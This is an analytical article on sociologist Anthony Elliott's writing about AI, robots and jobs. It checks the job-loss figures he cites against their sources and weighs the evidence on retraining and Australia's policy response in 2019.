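# Anthony Elliott on AI, automation and the future of work

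## Anthony Elliott and the dispute over robots and jobs

Anthony Elliott is a sociologist in Adelaide, Australia, who writes about how artificial intelligence and robotics affect everyday life, including work. He has published four books on the subject since 2019, adding to a long debate about whether machines will leave large numbers of people without jobs. He rejects both the view that AI will change little and the view that it will change everything. He still argues that machines are already destroying jobs and widening inequality, and that education and retraining, which he supports, will not be enough.

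### From identity to AI

Elliott is Bradley Distinguished Professor of Sociology at Adelaide University and directs its Jean Monnet Centre of Excellence for Digital Transformations, according to his staff profile, *Anthony Elliott*. In most writing by others about his AI books, he is listed at the University of South Australia, which has since merged with the University of Adelaide to form Adelaide University. He joined the University of South Australia in 2012 to direct a research institute and later became dean of external engagement. Before that, he studied politics and sociology at Melbourne, took a doctorate in social theory at Cambridge under Anthony Giddens, one of the best-known British sociologists of his generation, and held posts at the University of Kent and at Flinders University in Adelaide.

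For most of his career, Elliott studied how people form an identity and how globalisation affects it. He began studying robots fairly late. In 2016 the Australian Research Council awarded him and three colleagues $429,401 for a project called "Enhanced Humans, Robotics and the Future of Work". From 2017 to 2019 he sat on the expert group that wrote a national report on AI for the Australian Council of Learned Academies.

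Elliott's writing on jobs draws heavily on his earlier idea of *new individualism*, his term for a culture that expects people to reinvent themselves continually. He developed it with the American sociologist Charles Lemert in *The New Individualism* (2006), where they describe a "reinvention craze" that runs from self-help and therapy to management restructurings and corporate downsizing. In *The New Individualist Perspective*, Elliott (2010) lists its ingredients as constant self-reinvention, a hunger for instant change, a fascination with speed and a preoccupation with the short term. He connects them with the decline of the job for life, since people who move from contract to contract have to stay flexible to stay employed. Carrigan (2013), in a critical review titled *Realism, Reflexivity, Conflation, and Individualism*, sums up the thesis as an unavoidable burden on each person to manage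 their own life. Elliott had this burden in mind when he later wrote about workers whom politicians urge to keep updating their skills.

### The books on AI

Work gets very uneven attention across the four books.

- *The Culture of AI* (2019): robots and algorithms are destroying low-wage jobs and have begun on skilled ones, and continuous retraining is an optimistic answer.
- *Making Sense of AI* (2021): one chapter deals with automation and employment, and Elliott argues there that workers need a say over the place of work in their lives as well as more skills.
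- *Algorithmic Intimacy* (2022): the subject is dating apps, therapy chatbots and friendship, and work comes in only at the edges, where Elliott discusses how algorithms organise professional as well as personal relations.
- *Algorithms of Anxiety* (2024): losing one's job to a machine appears as one of the many fears that people now have about AI.

(Some reviewers date *Making Sense of AI* to 2022 and *Algorithmic Intimacy* to 2023. Booksellers list the former for October 2021 and the latter for October 2022.)

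Elliott's books share a claim about the present stage of society, which he calls *algorithmic modernity* and in which people hand more and more decisions to smart machines. In an interview, the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2024), he described it as a new phase of modernity in which calculation, prediction and data collection intensify sharply. The abstract of a lecture he gave in Japan, International Christian University's *Algorithms of Anxiety* (2024), goes further and calls it an "altogether new" stage. Smithies (2025), in *Book Review*, an assessment of Elliott's book *Algorithms of Anxiety*, suspects that the label is a category error, because algorithms are only one component of a much larger system of software, networks, servers and microchips, and suggests that digital modernity would be a better term. The complaint seems fair where jobs are concerned, since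 a firm that replaces a worker has to buy, install and maintain much more than an algorithm.

### Six bricklayers and a robot

The terms technological unemployment, reskilling and deskilling recur in this debate, and people often confuse them. One of Elliott's examples helps to distinguish them. According to University College Dublin's *The Culture of AI* (2020), he cites a bricklaying robot from the New York company Construction Robotics that can lay 3,000 bricks a day, compared with about 500 for an average construction worker.

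On a building site, six bricklayers might together lay 3,000 bricks a day. If the contractor brings in the robot and keeps one of the six to load it and finish the corners, five people lose their jobs to a machine. *Technological unemployment* means joblessness that arises because machines replace workers faster than new work appears, so the loss of these five jobs does not by itself amount to it. Brick walls may become cheaper, so that customers order more of them and the five are soon busy on other sites. Or customers may spend what they save on something else, and one of the five ends up working in a café.

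*Reskilling* means training workers for different tasks or occupations from those they have lost or may lose. One of the five might learn to maintain bricklaying robots; another might train as an electrician. If one technician can look after ten robots, ten such sites lose fifty bricklaying jobs and gain one technician's job. Even a good course in robot maintenance can't provide jobs for the other forty-nine bricklayers, who need vacancies elsewhere in the economy.

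The bricklayer who stayed now mostly loads and watches the machine, in a job that used to demand a trained eye and hand. This is *deskilling*, the loss of skill in a job, or in a worker, when machines take over the demanding parts. The job changes at once, and the worker's own skill fades gradually without practice. In *Book Review. Making Sense of AI*, Gubenko reads Elliott as saying that too much automation erodes skill and control, but that handing over routine tasks can also free people for more ambitious ones. Unemployment figures don't count a bricklayer who has lost the craft but kept the job, which is one reason a low jobless rate can't settle the whole argument about machines and work.

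### Sceptics and transformationalists

Elliott sorts opinion about AI into two camps, which the Polish sociologist Brzeziński defines in *Book Review*, which covers *Making Sense of AI* and *Algorithmic Intimacy*. *Sceptics* do not regard AI as a revolutionary change, while *transformationalists* are convinced that something entirely new is emerging in the economy and in society at large. Elliott had already used the same names for the two sides of the dispute over jobs in *The Culture of AI*.

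In *Robotics and jobs*, an extract from that book in The Adelaide Review, Elliott attributes to the sceptics the argument that automation creates skilled work for technicians and programmers, because robots cannot yet reprogram or service themselves. But, as with the bricklayers, a few technicians may be enough for a great many machines. A stronger argument for the sceptics is that machines make goods cheaper, which leaves customers with money to spend, and their spending creates jobs in trades unrelated to the machines.

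Deloitte's *Machines job destroyers or liberators* supports this version with figures on more than 400 types of job in Britain between 2004 and 2024. Manufacturing lost 700,000 jobs and secretarial occupations lost 600,000. Across the whole economy, 3.5 million jobs disappeared and 8.5 million appeared. These figures make it hard to believe that a wave of new technology must shrink employment. However, the totals do not show whether the former secretaries got any of the new jobs, and the period covers smartphones and online shopping but very little of the AI that companies now use.

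The transformationalists' best argument is a reply to that last point. In the past, people displaced by machines could move to work that machines could not do. Tractors replaced farmhands but could not keep accounts or answer telephones. The economic historian Skidelsky (2024), in *Presentation for the Miami Book Fair*, asks what will remain for people if robots can one day do everything humans do, and more cheaply. The historical record is no longer a guide if AI can learn new jobs about as fast as the economy creates them.

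Economics has an answer to Skidelsky's question. As long as machines, or the energy to run them, are scarce, it pays to use them where their advantage is greatest and leave the remaining work to people. But people might keep their jobs at wages too low to live on. Skidelsky also worries that no automatic mechanism ensures that everyone shares the gains from efficiency, and he thinks the social arrangements that used to secure rising wages have weakened over the past forty years.

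The disagreement is largely about whether AI is one more machine that takes over some tasks and leaves others, or a substitute for human labour in general. Current forecasts are divided in the same way, though mostly without Elliott's labels. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* contrasts warnings of mass unemployment from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and others with predictions by Goldman Sachs and the International Monetary Fund of a small rise in joblessness while economies adjust. Jerome Powell, speaking as chair of the US Federal Reserve, said that earlier technologies had eventually left enough jobs for people, but that "this may be different".

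So far, the state of the labour market fits the sceptics' view better. The Irish Times' *Yes, AI could steal your job* (June 2026) reported that, despite the headlines about AI lay-offs, very little was happening overall in many countries. Employers were dismissing few people but also hiring few, which is comfortable for people who have jobs but miserable for school-leavers looking for one.

### Where Elliott stands

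Elliott finds both camps simplistic. According to Brzeziński, he tries to take a middle position by setting out the varied risks and opportunities of AI. On employment, he accepts that firms become more efficient when they organise production around algorithms, but criticises over-optimistic assumptions about a "fourth industrial revolution", the popular name for the present wave of automation.

In the extract from *The Culture of AI*, Elliott rejects the more sweeping predictions, writing that automation should not be taken to mean the progressive loss of all employment. He also disagrees with the sceptics, calling the evidence that robots create enough new jobs "increasingly brittle". According to the publisher's announcement of the book, *Adrift in today's sea of AI*, he expects some jobs to disappear, technology to enhance others, and new work to emerge. He also stresses that these changes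 are unfolding unevenly across the world. If he is right, no single prediction about work from either camp will hold for everyone.

Elliott had taken a similar line before, in the debate over globalisation. His 2010 essay described sceptics, who used trade and investment figures from the late nineteenth century to argue that nothing unprecedented was happening, and anti-globalisers, who treated the global economy as a total system with only bad effects. He rejected both views and concluded that the world had changed profoundly, rather than taking a position halfway between them.

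Elliott told the Blog of the APA that the digital revolution is "the most transformative force in the world today". University College Dublin reports his short answer to whether robots will destroy jobs as most likely "yes". He also announces a new stage of modernity, so he can hardly be neutral between people who see a new order emerging and people who don't. He seems to object to the transformationalists mainly because they expect the change to be uniform and total, but he does not think they exaggerate its importance. Readers who want him to say exactly how far he agrees with them may be frustrated. Gubenko complains that in much of *Making Sense of AI* Elliott paraphrases other people's views and settles for the role of a moderator.

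Sceptics and transformationalists disagree about how much AI changes. This dispute is easily confused with the one between optimists and pessimists, which is about whether the change is good. A software executive and a union organiser might both expect AI to take over most office work within ten years, which would make them both transformationalists, but one might be delighted and the other appalled. A sceptic can be gloomy too, and might think that AI does rather little and that employers use the excitement about it as cover for lay-offs they wanted anyway. Brzeziński's summary blurs the distinction somewhat, because it lists risks and opportunities, which bear on whether the change is good, without addressing how big the change is.

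Elliott also rejects the choice between optimism and pessimism, as the Japanese reviewer Akimaru (秋丸, 2025) notes in *＜書評＞Anthony Elliott, Algorithmic Intimacy*. According to Gubenko, Elliott concludes in *Making Sense of AI* that AI is as likely to help with problems such as inequality and climate change as to make them worse. He has not always been so balanced. Smithies finds *Algorithms of Anxiety* so negative that it leaves readers feeling powerless.

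In a July 2019 statement from the University of South Australia (2019), Elliott said that Australia had to balance the promise of "unprecedented technological transformation" in manufacturing and the wider economy against growing risks, including technological unemployment. He allowed that AI could do good or harm, but in both cases he assumed that the change would be very large.

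## The Culture of AI (2019) on lost jobs and the limits of retraining

In *The Culture of AI*, Elliott argues at length that machines destroy jobs. An extract in The Adelaide Review contains the main steps of his argument, which begins with the spread of job losses from low-wage to skilled work. In a passage that University College Dublin quotes, he calls robotics "largely collar blind", meaning that it threatens office staff as well as manual workers. One of his examples is LegalZoom, an automated online service that became one of the best-known legal brands in America without being a traditional law firm.

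Elliott answers the sceptics' hope of new technical jobs by citing the futurist Martin Ford, who argues that the US economy has become steadily worse at creating jobs. He adds that the digital economy produces monopolies and widens the gap between rich and poor, as many highly skilled professionals grow wealthier and other workers end up unemployed. Economists, think-tanks and politicians recommend education and retraining, but Elliott thinks that they overestimate how far people can keep reinventing themselves, and that technology often leaves workers less skilled.

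Elliott is specific about who will lose jobs first, who will gain and which popular remedy will disappoint, though elsewhere he can seem to say more about how important AI is than about what sort of change it brings. He is much vaguer about how many jobs will go and how soon. For that he relies on other people's figures, several of which differ in his book from the originals.

### Forecasts of jobs lost by the million

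Elliott cites a 2017 World Economic Forum report for the forecast that 15 developed countries would have a net loss of over 5 million jobs by 2020. But the figure comes from the Forum's 2016 report, *The Future of Jobs*, and the 15 economies include China, India and Brazil. The Forum asked executives at 371 companies, most of them large, how they expected jobs in their industries to change between 2015 and 2020. It then scaled up their answers to whole economies and estimated that 7.1 million jobs would be lost and 2 million gained.

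Those economies had about 1.86 billion workers. Even without China's 770 million, for whom the Forum lacked comparable data, the net loss is less than 0.5 per cent. The executives expected robotics to add jobs on balance. Two-thirds of the losses were in office and administrative work, where they expected mobile internet, cloud software and data analysis to make people redundant. This fits Elliott's claim that the threat extends beyond manual work, but gives little support to his emphasis on robots.

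It is almost impossible to tell whether the forecast came true. In 2020 the pandemic put far more than 5 million people out of work for reasons unrelated to technology, and even in a normal year the cause of a half a per cent change would be hard to trace.

Elliott takes a much larger number from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. He says the ILO predicts that robots are likely to replace over 137 million workers in Cambodia, Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam "in the near future". The Daily Sabah's *Millions of SE Asian jobs may be lost to automation* (2016) describes the same 137 million as workers at high risk of losing their jobs over the next two decades. They made up 56 per cent of salaried workers in the five countries, so Elliott in effect says that most employees there will soon be out of a job. A high risk is a weaker claim,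 because employers may find that people are cheaper than the machines, and workers who do lose their jobs may find others.

Halfway through the two decades, in July 2026, the ILO looked at the region again, this time at generative AI, which produces text and images. According to its report *Generative AI and labour markets in ASEAN* (2026), nearly 80 million people in Southeast Asia work in occupations that this technology could affect to some degree, but only 3.3 per cent of all workers are in the most exposed ones. The ILO's press release, *AI may affect nearly 80 million workers in the ASEAN region*, adds that there is no evidence so far of large-scale job losses and that employment in highly exposed occupations is still growing. This does not refute the older forecast, which covered other kinds of automation, singled out garment workers and runs until about 2036. But the ILO would almost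 certainly have noticed if robots had already replaced anything close to half the employees in five countries.

### Farms, factories and a robot bricklayer

Elliott takes his longer-run figures from Jeffrey Sachs, an economist at Columbia University. Farm workers made up 36 per cent of the American labour force in 1900 and less than 1 per cent in 2015. Production workers in mining, construction and manufacturing fell from 24 to 14 per cent, which Elliott describes as a sharp decline in their numbers. Their share fell, but their number tripled, from about 7 million to about 21 million, because the American workforce grew from roughly 29 million to roughly 150 million over the period. Farm work did collapse, but the total number of people in work grew about fivefold.

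This history therefore supports the sceptics on the quantity of work, but Sachs is more concerned with who gets the proceeds. In a table of the skills that different sectors need, he classes goods production as highly predictable work that takes low to moderate expertise, which is very close to Elliott's description of the jobs most at risk. He had discussed the consequences for incomes in an earlier Boston Globe essay, *Smart machines and the future of jobs* (2016), where he reports that labour's share of US national income fell from around 68 per cent in 1947 to 60 per cent in 2013. In car manufacturing, where robots had already displaced many assembly workers, wages fell from 57 to 47 per cent of value added between 1997 and 2014. He fears a downward spiral in which machines depress young people's wages, the young save less, and the next generation starts out poorer still.

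Elliott's figure of 3,000 bricks a day is accurate for the bricklaying robot at full speed. The Real Deal (2018), a property magazine, bases it on one brick every 8.5 seconds for an eight-hour shift (which would give almost 3,400). An earlier article, IBTimes UK's *Bricklaying robot SAM works four times faster*, put the output at 800 to 1,200 bricks a day. In ASME's *Safety and Efficiency, Brick by Brick*, the manufacturer's co-founder Scott Peters recommends the robot for long, straight walls but not for buildings with many turns. The company's robots cost between $75,000 and $500,000, according to Fortune (2019), and builders with thin profit margins were cautious about new technology. A bricklayer's job was probably much safer in 2019 than a ratio of six to one suggests.

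### Six jobs lost for every robot

Elliott also writes that every new robot in the workplace leads to at least six job losses. He names no source in the extract, but the figure is close to an estimate by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who circulated a working paper in 2017 and published the final version in 2020. The US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market* (2017), gives an average drop of 5.6 workers for each industrial robot added to a local labour market.

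In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) studied what happens to a whole area, including its shops and builders, when its factories install robots. They compared 722 American commuting zones, which roughly correspond to local labour markets. They estimated each zone's exposure to advances in robotics rather than relying on its actual robot use, because firms may buy robots for reasons that also affect employment, such as bad labour relations. To do this, they combined the zone's mix of industries before the robots arrived with the speed at which each industry adopted robots in European countries that were ahead of the United States. A zone full of car plants therefore scores higher than one full of insurance offices, whatever the local managers decided. They then compared changes in employment and wages across the zones between 1990 and 2007.

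Zones with high exposure had not been doing worse than others between 1970 and 1990, which makes it less likely that they were already in long decline. The results also held when Acemoglu and Restrepo allowed for Chinese imports and the loss of routine jobs. The car industry accounts for much of the difference in exposure between zones, so anything else that hurt car towns in those years could distort the estimate. To check this, they measured the effect of robots in other industries separately and found it was similar.

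One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.39 percentage points relative to other zones. In a zone with 500,000 people of working age, 300,000 of them in work, that would mean 300 more robots and 1,950 fewer jobs, or 6.5 jobs per robot, which Acemoglu and Restrepo give as "about six". Most of the 1,950 people never worked near a robot. Only about a third of the lost jobs are in manufacturing, and the rest are in places such as shops and building firms, whose customers have less to spend.

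The national loss is smaller because robots make goods cheaper for people in other zones, and households all over the country share in the profits. With these gains included, the fall is 0.2 percentage points, or 1,000 jobs for 300 robots in the same example, which is 3.3 jobs per robot. Acemoglu and Restrepo advise more caution about this number than about the local one, because it depends on assumptions about trade between zones.

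Elliott's "at least six" is therefore the local loss, and he appears to have turned a rounded average into a minimum. In their 2017 draft, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that each additional robot per thousand workers reduced employment by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points, which is less than their final local estimate. But when they extended the period to 2014, the local loss fell to about four jobs per robot and the national loss to a little over two. They suggest that wages kept adjusting and that some of the jobs may have come back.

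The study still supports Elliott on several points. Job losses were concentrated in routine manual occupations, and wages fell mainly for low and middle earners. Acemoglu and Restrepo also found no local job growth in other occupations, even though about two-thirds of a robot's cost goes to the specialists who install, program and maintain it. The sceptics are right that robots create work for technicians, but not enough to offset the local job losses.

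The result is much harder to extend to AI, as Elliott does when he discusses robots and algorithms together. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no such harm from other computer technology or from investment in machinery generally, and they treated AI's effect on jobs as an open question. They estimated that robots had reduced US employment by about 400,000 jobs, a limited number because there were still relatively few robots.

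### The illusion of new individualism

People who lose their jobs to machines are usually told to learn something new. Elliott objects to what this advice assumes about people. In the Adelaide Review extract, he describes an imagined worker of the future who is "endlessly pliable" and always up to date in digital skills. He calls this ideal of constant self-reinvention the illusion of new individualism, and regards it as distinctively Western.

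He also objects, more practically, that technology often has a deskilling effect on millions of ordinary workers, and that the automation of low-skilled jobs has not necessarily given people more chances to study or retrain. He concludes that continuous retraining is "optimistic at best".

These claims are in tension. If new jobs demand skills that routine workers lack, as Elliott also says, that is a reason to train them, but if technology makes jobs less demanding, training may be a waste of time. Both claims can be true if work is splitting into a few demanding jobs and many undemanding ones. A warehouse worker might then pass a programming course and find that most nearby vacancies are still in warehouses. Elliott doesn't say this explicitly, and he cites only unspecified "recent evidence" for his doubts about retraining.

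Three of the sources Elliott uses for job losses recommend retraining, the remedy he doubts. The ILO wanted workers to learn to work alongside digital machines. Sachs wants lifelong training and more apprenticeships. The World Economic Forum called retraining critical and urged individuals to take "a proactive approach to their own lifelong learning", which comes close to describing new individualism, but it also asked companies to retrain their own staff and governments to help. Sachs goes further and would tax rich shareholders to help poorer young workers, and he wants health care and other benefits to follow people from job to job. Elliott has a good case against politicians who only tell workers to reinvent themselves, but it is weaker against proposals like these, which would give workers support.

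### Why employers keep people

Peter Fleming, who studies organisations, shares Elliott's worry about bad jobs but does not expect mass unemployment. In *Robots and Organization Studies* (2018), he points out that British unemployment in 2017 was at its lowest since 1975, after more than 25 years of computers in the workplace. He proposes the term *bounded automation* for how wages, power relations and the nature of the task limit what employers do with machines.

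Wages affect automation because a machine has to be cheaper than the person it replaces. In Delhi, a man dives into blocked sewers for £3.50 a day, while in London machines do most of this work. Similarly, a builder who can hire bricklayers cheaply has little reason to spend half a million dollars on a robot.

Workers' power can encourage automation or deter it. Fleming thinks that employers sometimes automate to get rid of workers who strike, citing Port Botany in Sydney, where robotic vehicles now move containers at a terminal whose operator fought a bitter dispute with the dockers' union in 1998. On the London Underground, the union is so strong that full automation would cause more trouble than it is worth, at least for now. Some tasks also seem to need a person. Airliners fly themselves for most of a journey, but passengers may not want to board one without a pilot.

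Fleming expects the result to be a well-paid elite, a large group of partly automated jobs and another group of jobs too cheap to be worth automating. In the partly automated jobs, pay tends to fall when the machine does as much as possible and almost anyone can do the rest. This explains deskilling better than Elliott does in the extract, because it shows why employers would want to deskill work. It also suggests that training alone won't help much. Fleming wants to combine protecting workers' skills with works councils and other ways of giving employees collective power.

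But machines may have done harm even when unemployment is low, since robots can eliminate 2,000 jobs in one area while the national figures improve for other reasons. The limits Fleming describes can also shift. Low wages protect a job only while the machine is more expensive, and copying software is much cheaper than building another robot. In 2018 he was confident that call centres would still need people, because customers who think hackers are in their bank account want to speak to a human, but that already looks less certain.

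### Layoffs and freelance work in 2026

Goldman Sachs now thinks AI is reducing employment in customer service, marketing, graphic design and parts of the technology industry. According to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), the bank counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, a small number in an American workforce of more than 160 million. But the count depends on what companies choose to say. Some may blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway, and others may stop hiring instead of laying people off.

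Goldman also estimates that construction jobs tied to data centres are 319,000 above trend. So the building boom has added more jobs than companies say they have cut because of AI, much as the sceptics would expect. But a graphic designer who wanted one of these jobs would need the kind of reinvention that Elliott doubts, and some of the work will end when the buildings are finished.

The occupations on Goldman's list are mostly white-collar, which supports Elliott's phrase "collar blind" better than most of the evidence he had in 2019. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, supports it more strongly. It tests AI systems on freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best system then scored 2.5 per cent. Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing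 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

An AI system that can do a project as well as a professional has not necessarily taken anyone's job, and Fleming's limits may hold for some time inside large firms. They are probably weakest for freelancers, who rarely have a union. Clients can stop sending them work without dismissing anyone, so even a designer who loses all her clients will not appear in any count of layoffs.

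## Elliott's 2019 proposals for how Australia should respond

In 2019, Elliott called continuous retraining "optimistic at best" in *The Culture of AI*, but he also recommended lifelong learning and short courses to the Australian public. He made these recommendations in a report for the government, written with six co-authors, and in an essay and a press statement of his own.

### The ACOLA report

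The Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA) combines the country's four national academies, which cover science, the humanities, the social sciences and engineering. The National Science and Technology Council and Australia's Chief Scientist commissioned ACOLA to study AI, partly to find out what education and skills the country would need as jobs changed. ACOLA released its report, *The effective and ethical development of artificial intelligence* (Walsh, Levy and colleagues, 2019), in Canberra on 30 July 2019. The report covers topics from farming to autonomous weapons, and discusses jobs and training mainly in a chapter on society and the individual.

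Elliott's background paper for that chapter was about identity. Other experts supplied the papers on employment and education, so he may not have drafted the findings on jobs, though he signed them. He may have drafted one passage, since it gives World Economic Forum and ILO forecasts in almost the same words as his book.

The seven authors treat these numbers more cautiously than Elliott does in the book. They compare them with a study's estimate that only about a fifth of workers are in occupations likely to shrink, and they warn that such forecasts often depend on subjective judgements of how routine or creative a job is. For Australia, the estimates they collect of jobs at risk range from half a million to nearly 40 per cent of all jobs, roughly ten times as many.

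Their main reason for caution is that AI usually takes over individual tasks, and most jobs involve several. They cite a study for Google Australia in which a typical sales assistant spent 12 hours a week in 2000 on tasks that machines could do, such as scanning items, and 3 hours in 2015. The 9 hours saved went to helping customers. But the study assumes a 40-hour week in both years, and a shop that saves those 9 hours can also cut the assistant's hours or employ fewer assistants.

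Walsh and colleagues conclude that Australia should prepare even if change comes more slowly than people expect. They think preparing existing workers may matter more than the country's success in AI research. They want training to cover unrelated industries as well as AI, and suggest considering income support for people who cannot retrain. They also discuss a universal basic income, a regular unconditional payment to everyone, citing a cost of 5 to 10 per cent of GDP.

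In education, the proposals put unusual weight on human skills such as negotiation, creativity, critical thinking and emotional literacy, and recommend teaching the humanities alongside science and engineering. But one of their case studies suggests that these skills are a less safe basis for a career than the proposals imply. It describes how software could take over much of assessing patients, choosing treatments and checking the results in psychology, a job that people often assume machines can't do. It predicts that the profession will need only a small proportion of the psychologists now working.

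They also worry about who will be able to get the new jobs. People with less education are more likely to do routine work, as are young people from poor or remote areas. If middle-skilled jobs disappear, low-paid workers also lose the next step up, even if they are willing to learn.

Finally, the authors propose an independently led AI body that would bring together government, industry, universities and the public. It could write rules, monitor and enforce them, and settle disputes, somewhat as Australia's communications regulator does for broadcasters and phone companies. Jobs would be a small part of its work. Industrial relations is listed as one possible research topic, along with human rights, psychology, regulation and business.

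### What Elliott asked for in his own name

Elliott (2019) published *How Australia can make AI work for our economy* in The Conversation on the day of the launch, and a trade website reposted it three days later. He states that the views are his own and not those of ACOLA or its panel, but much of the essay summarises the report, including the parts on lifelong learning and short courses. He presents the call for a national summit as his own view, although the seven authors had also suggested one.

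In his statement for the University of South Australia, Elliott said that Australia had to become "much more interventionist". He said it had come to the subject "quite late", because most advanced countries had already completed government-sponsored reviews of AI. He singled out the review by a British House of Lords committee as the benchmark.

An insurance clerk who types details from claim forms into a database could lose that work if her employer buys software that reads the forms. Digital literacy would help her run the software and notice when it misreads a form, which would give the company a reason to keep her. With better interpersonal skills, she might move to dealing with upset customers. Lifelong learning would let her adapt again if the software later took over the checking too.

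Elliott also expects *micro-credentials* to be useful. These are certificates for short courses in a single subject or skill, often taken online. The clerk could earn one in the evenings and show it to another employer, whereas a degree might cost her years of wages. But Walsh and colleagues point out that these certificates keep their value only if employers want the skills they certify. If local firms have never heard of the certificate, or have no vacancies, it won't help her much.

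A summit would help the clerk only indirectly. Elliott wanted politicians, business leaders and members of the community to work out a common framework for the ethical development of AI. The framework could include a duty to consult staff before automating their work, but he doesn't mention one. He also doesn't name trade unions among the participants, although the report he signed suggests involving them when firms automate.

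Elliott's call for intervention matters most to workers who can't find a job with their new skills. A government can subsidise wages, pay people while they train, or create jobs itself. Elliott does not choose between these options. He asks for policies that can cope with unexpected shifts, and for a mix of governance, regulation and support for industry. These proposals are broad enough to allow almost any policy.

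### How the proposals fit with the book

In the essay, Elliott wants "the development and deepening of digital literacy", but in the book extract in The Adelaide Review, he uses the same phrase when describing the conventional advice he criticises. He also tells Australians in the essay that they have to be "much more agile and prepared to change fast", which sounds a lot like the new individualism he criticises in the book.

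The two can be reconciled. In the book he objects to treating continuous retraining as a complete answer, but allows that the debate over it may be important. In the essay he gives a list that begins with governance and regulation and ends with digital literacy. On this reading, retraining is necessary but not sufficient, and a government that pays for courses still has to deal with monopolies, inequality and a possible shortage of jobs.

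This works for his remedies but not for his account of how machines affect jobs. In the book he emphasises deskilling, but in the essay he says automating routine tasks frees people up and probably increases demand for critical thinking and interpersonal skills. If the book's account of the insurance clerk is right, she will end up watching a screen, and a course in critical thinking will be of little use to her at work. The optimistic passage in the essay summarises the joint report, so it may reflect the committee's view more than his, but he endorses it without raising any of the doubts he had just published.

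The ACOLA report contains a better way to connect the two claims. Walsh and colleagues describe purchasing staff at a Scandinavian car company who had a good deal of responsibility until new technology left them mostly following standard procedures, with less need for skill but a heavier workload. They argue that such outcomes depend partly on how managers design jobs, and that jobs are poor when firms automate what they can and give people the remaining tasks. If they are right, training the clerk will help only if her employer gives her work that uses it. Elliott could have called for intervention in how employers design jobs.

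### Whether retraining helps people who lose their jobs

Much of the best evidence on retraining comes from the United States, where the Trade Adjustment Assistance programme encouraged displaced workers to retrain and paid them unemployment benefit for longer than usual. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2022), the economist Benjamin Hyman studied 300,000 workers over 20 years. Officials assigned each case more or less by chance to an investigator, and some investigators approved many more cases than others, so Hyman could compare workers who had lenient investigators with those who had strict ones. This was fairer than comparing people inside and outside the programme, who might have had different prospects anyway.

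Ten years later, the approved workers had earned $50,000 more in total because they had higher incomes and more of them stayed in the labour force, but the yearly gains faded out over the decade. The Hamilton Project, an American economic policy group, estimated in an older paper that a typical worker who loses a long-held job earns about $220,000 less by retirement. The two figures cover different people and years, but a rough comparison suggests that the programme made up for perhaps a quarter of such a loss.

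Earlier studies were less favourable. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, four evaluations, the last from 2012, found that the programme did not improve participants' employment. Heritage is a conservative think-tank that wanted Congress to end the programme, but it did not conduct the evaluations. Hyman's study deserves more weight because it relies on something close to a lottery. But the workers he studied received extra benefits as well as training, so he can't credit the whole gain to the training.

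Hyman, Lahey and colleagues later studied the kind of worker Elliott had in mind. In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, they analysed 1.9 million periods of publicly funded training in the United States between 2012 and 2024. They compared the trainees with similar people who had asked for help but received only job search assistance. One of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the trainees from jobs most exposed to AI were often customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks. Training raised this group's earnings by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 a quarter by 2022–2024.

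These gains came mainly from moving into jobs that AI affects less, and to a lesser extent from courses in skills that complement AI. In the first version of the study, which Marginal Revolution's *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025) quotes, people who aimed for AI-intensive jobs gained 29 per cent less than similar workers who chose more general training. The researchers have since revised their results and now stress that workers in many occupations can benefit from moving towards AI-intensive work. But the insurance clerk might do better to train as a nurse than to earn certificates in AI. On this point, ACOLA's advice to train people for unrelated industries looks wiser than Elliott's emphasis on digital literacy.

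The comparison is weaker evidence than a lottery would provide, since people who enrol in a course may be more determined than those who only ask for help with their search. The first version also attributed the gains mostly to the most recent years in the data, when employers were short of staff. Training seems to help most when jobs are plentiful, which is a problem for anyone counting on courses to solve mass unemployment. In mid-2026 employers in many countries were hiring few people, so new trainees may gain less.

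Displaced workers can also benefit from payments without retraining. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, studied payments to people who had lost their jobs and accepted new ones at lower pay. Only workers above a certain age qualified, so they compared workers just above and just below that age. Eligible workers were more likely to have a job soon afterwards and earned more in the long run, largely because they spent less time out of work. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) recommends combining compensation with help to adjust.

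Many workers never take training courses. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, finds that participation in adult education is stagnating or falling in many of these countries, even though governments agree that it is important. Older people, migrants and people with few qualifications train much less than others. Some lack money or time, some expect little benefit, and some had such a bad time at school that they doubt they can learn. These findings fit well with Elliott's criticism of the idea of the endlessly adaptable worker.

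Governments can lower some of these barriers. Spain pays 70 per cent of the cost of micro-credentials for people aged 25 to 64, and learners or their employers pay the rest. For employees of small firms, Germany generally covers the full cost of approved courses and 75 per cent of wages during training. These workers can therefore retrain before losing their jobs and without losing much income, which is much closer to "interventionist" than an evening course that the clerk pays for.

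The two large American studies measure what happened after people went through a training programme. They don't test continuous retraining, the idea Elliott called optimistic, and it is unclear whether someone could repeat those gains every few years as AI takes over one occupation after another.

### What Australia has done since

The summit Elliott had called for took place within four months, though there is no sign that his appeal prompted it. The government held a national meeting on AI, called Techtonic, at Old Parliament House in Canberra on 15 November 2019 (Committee for Melbourne, *A Federal Government Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). Karen Andrews, the industry minister, said in her *Opening keynote at Techtonic* that she had seen the need for it herself. She told an audience of AI specialists that AI would create jobs rather than destroy them, and that the challenge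 was to turn the public's anxiety into excitement. The week before, the government had published a set of ethical principles for AI, which met part of Elliott's request for a common framework. Andrews's successor addressed a second summit (Porter, *Techtonic 2.0*, 2021).

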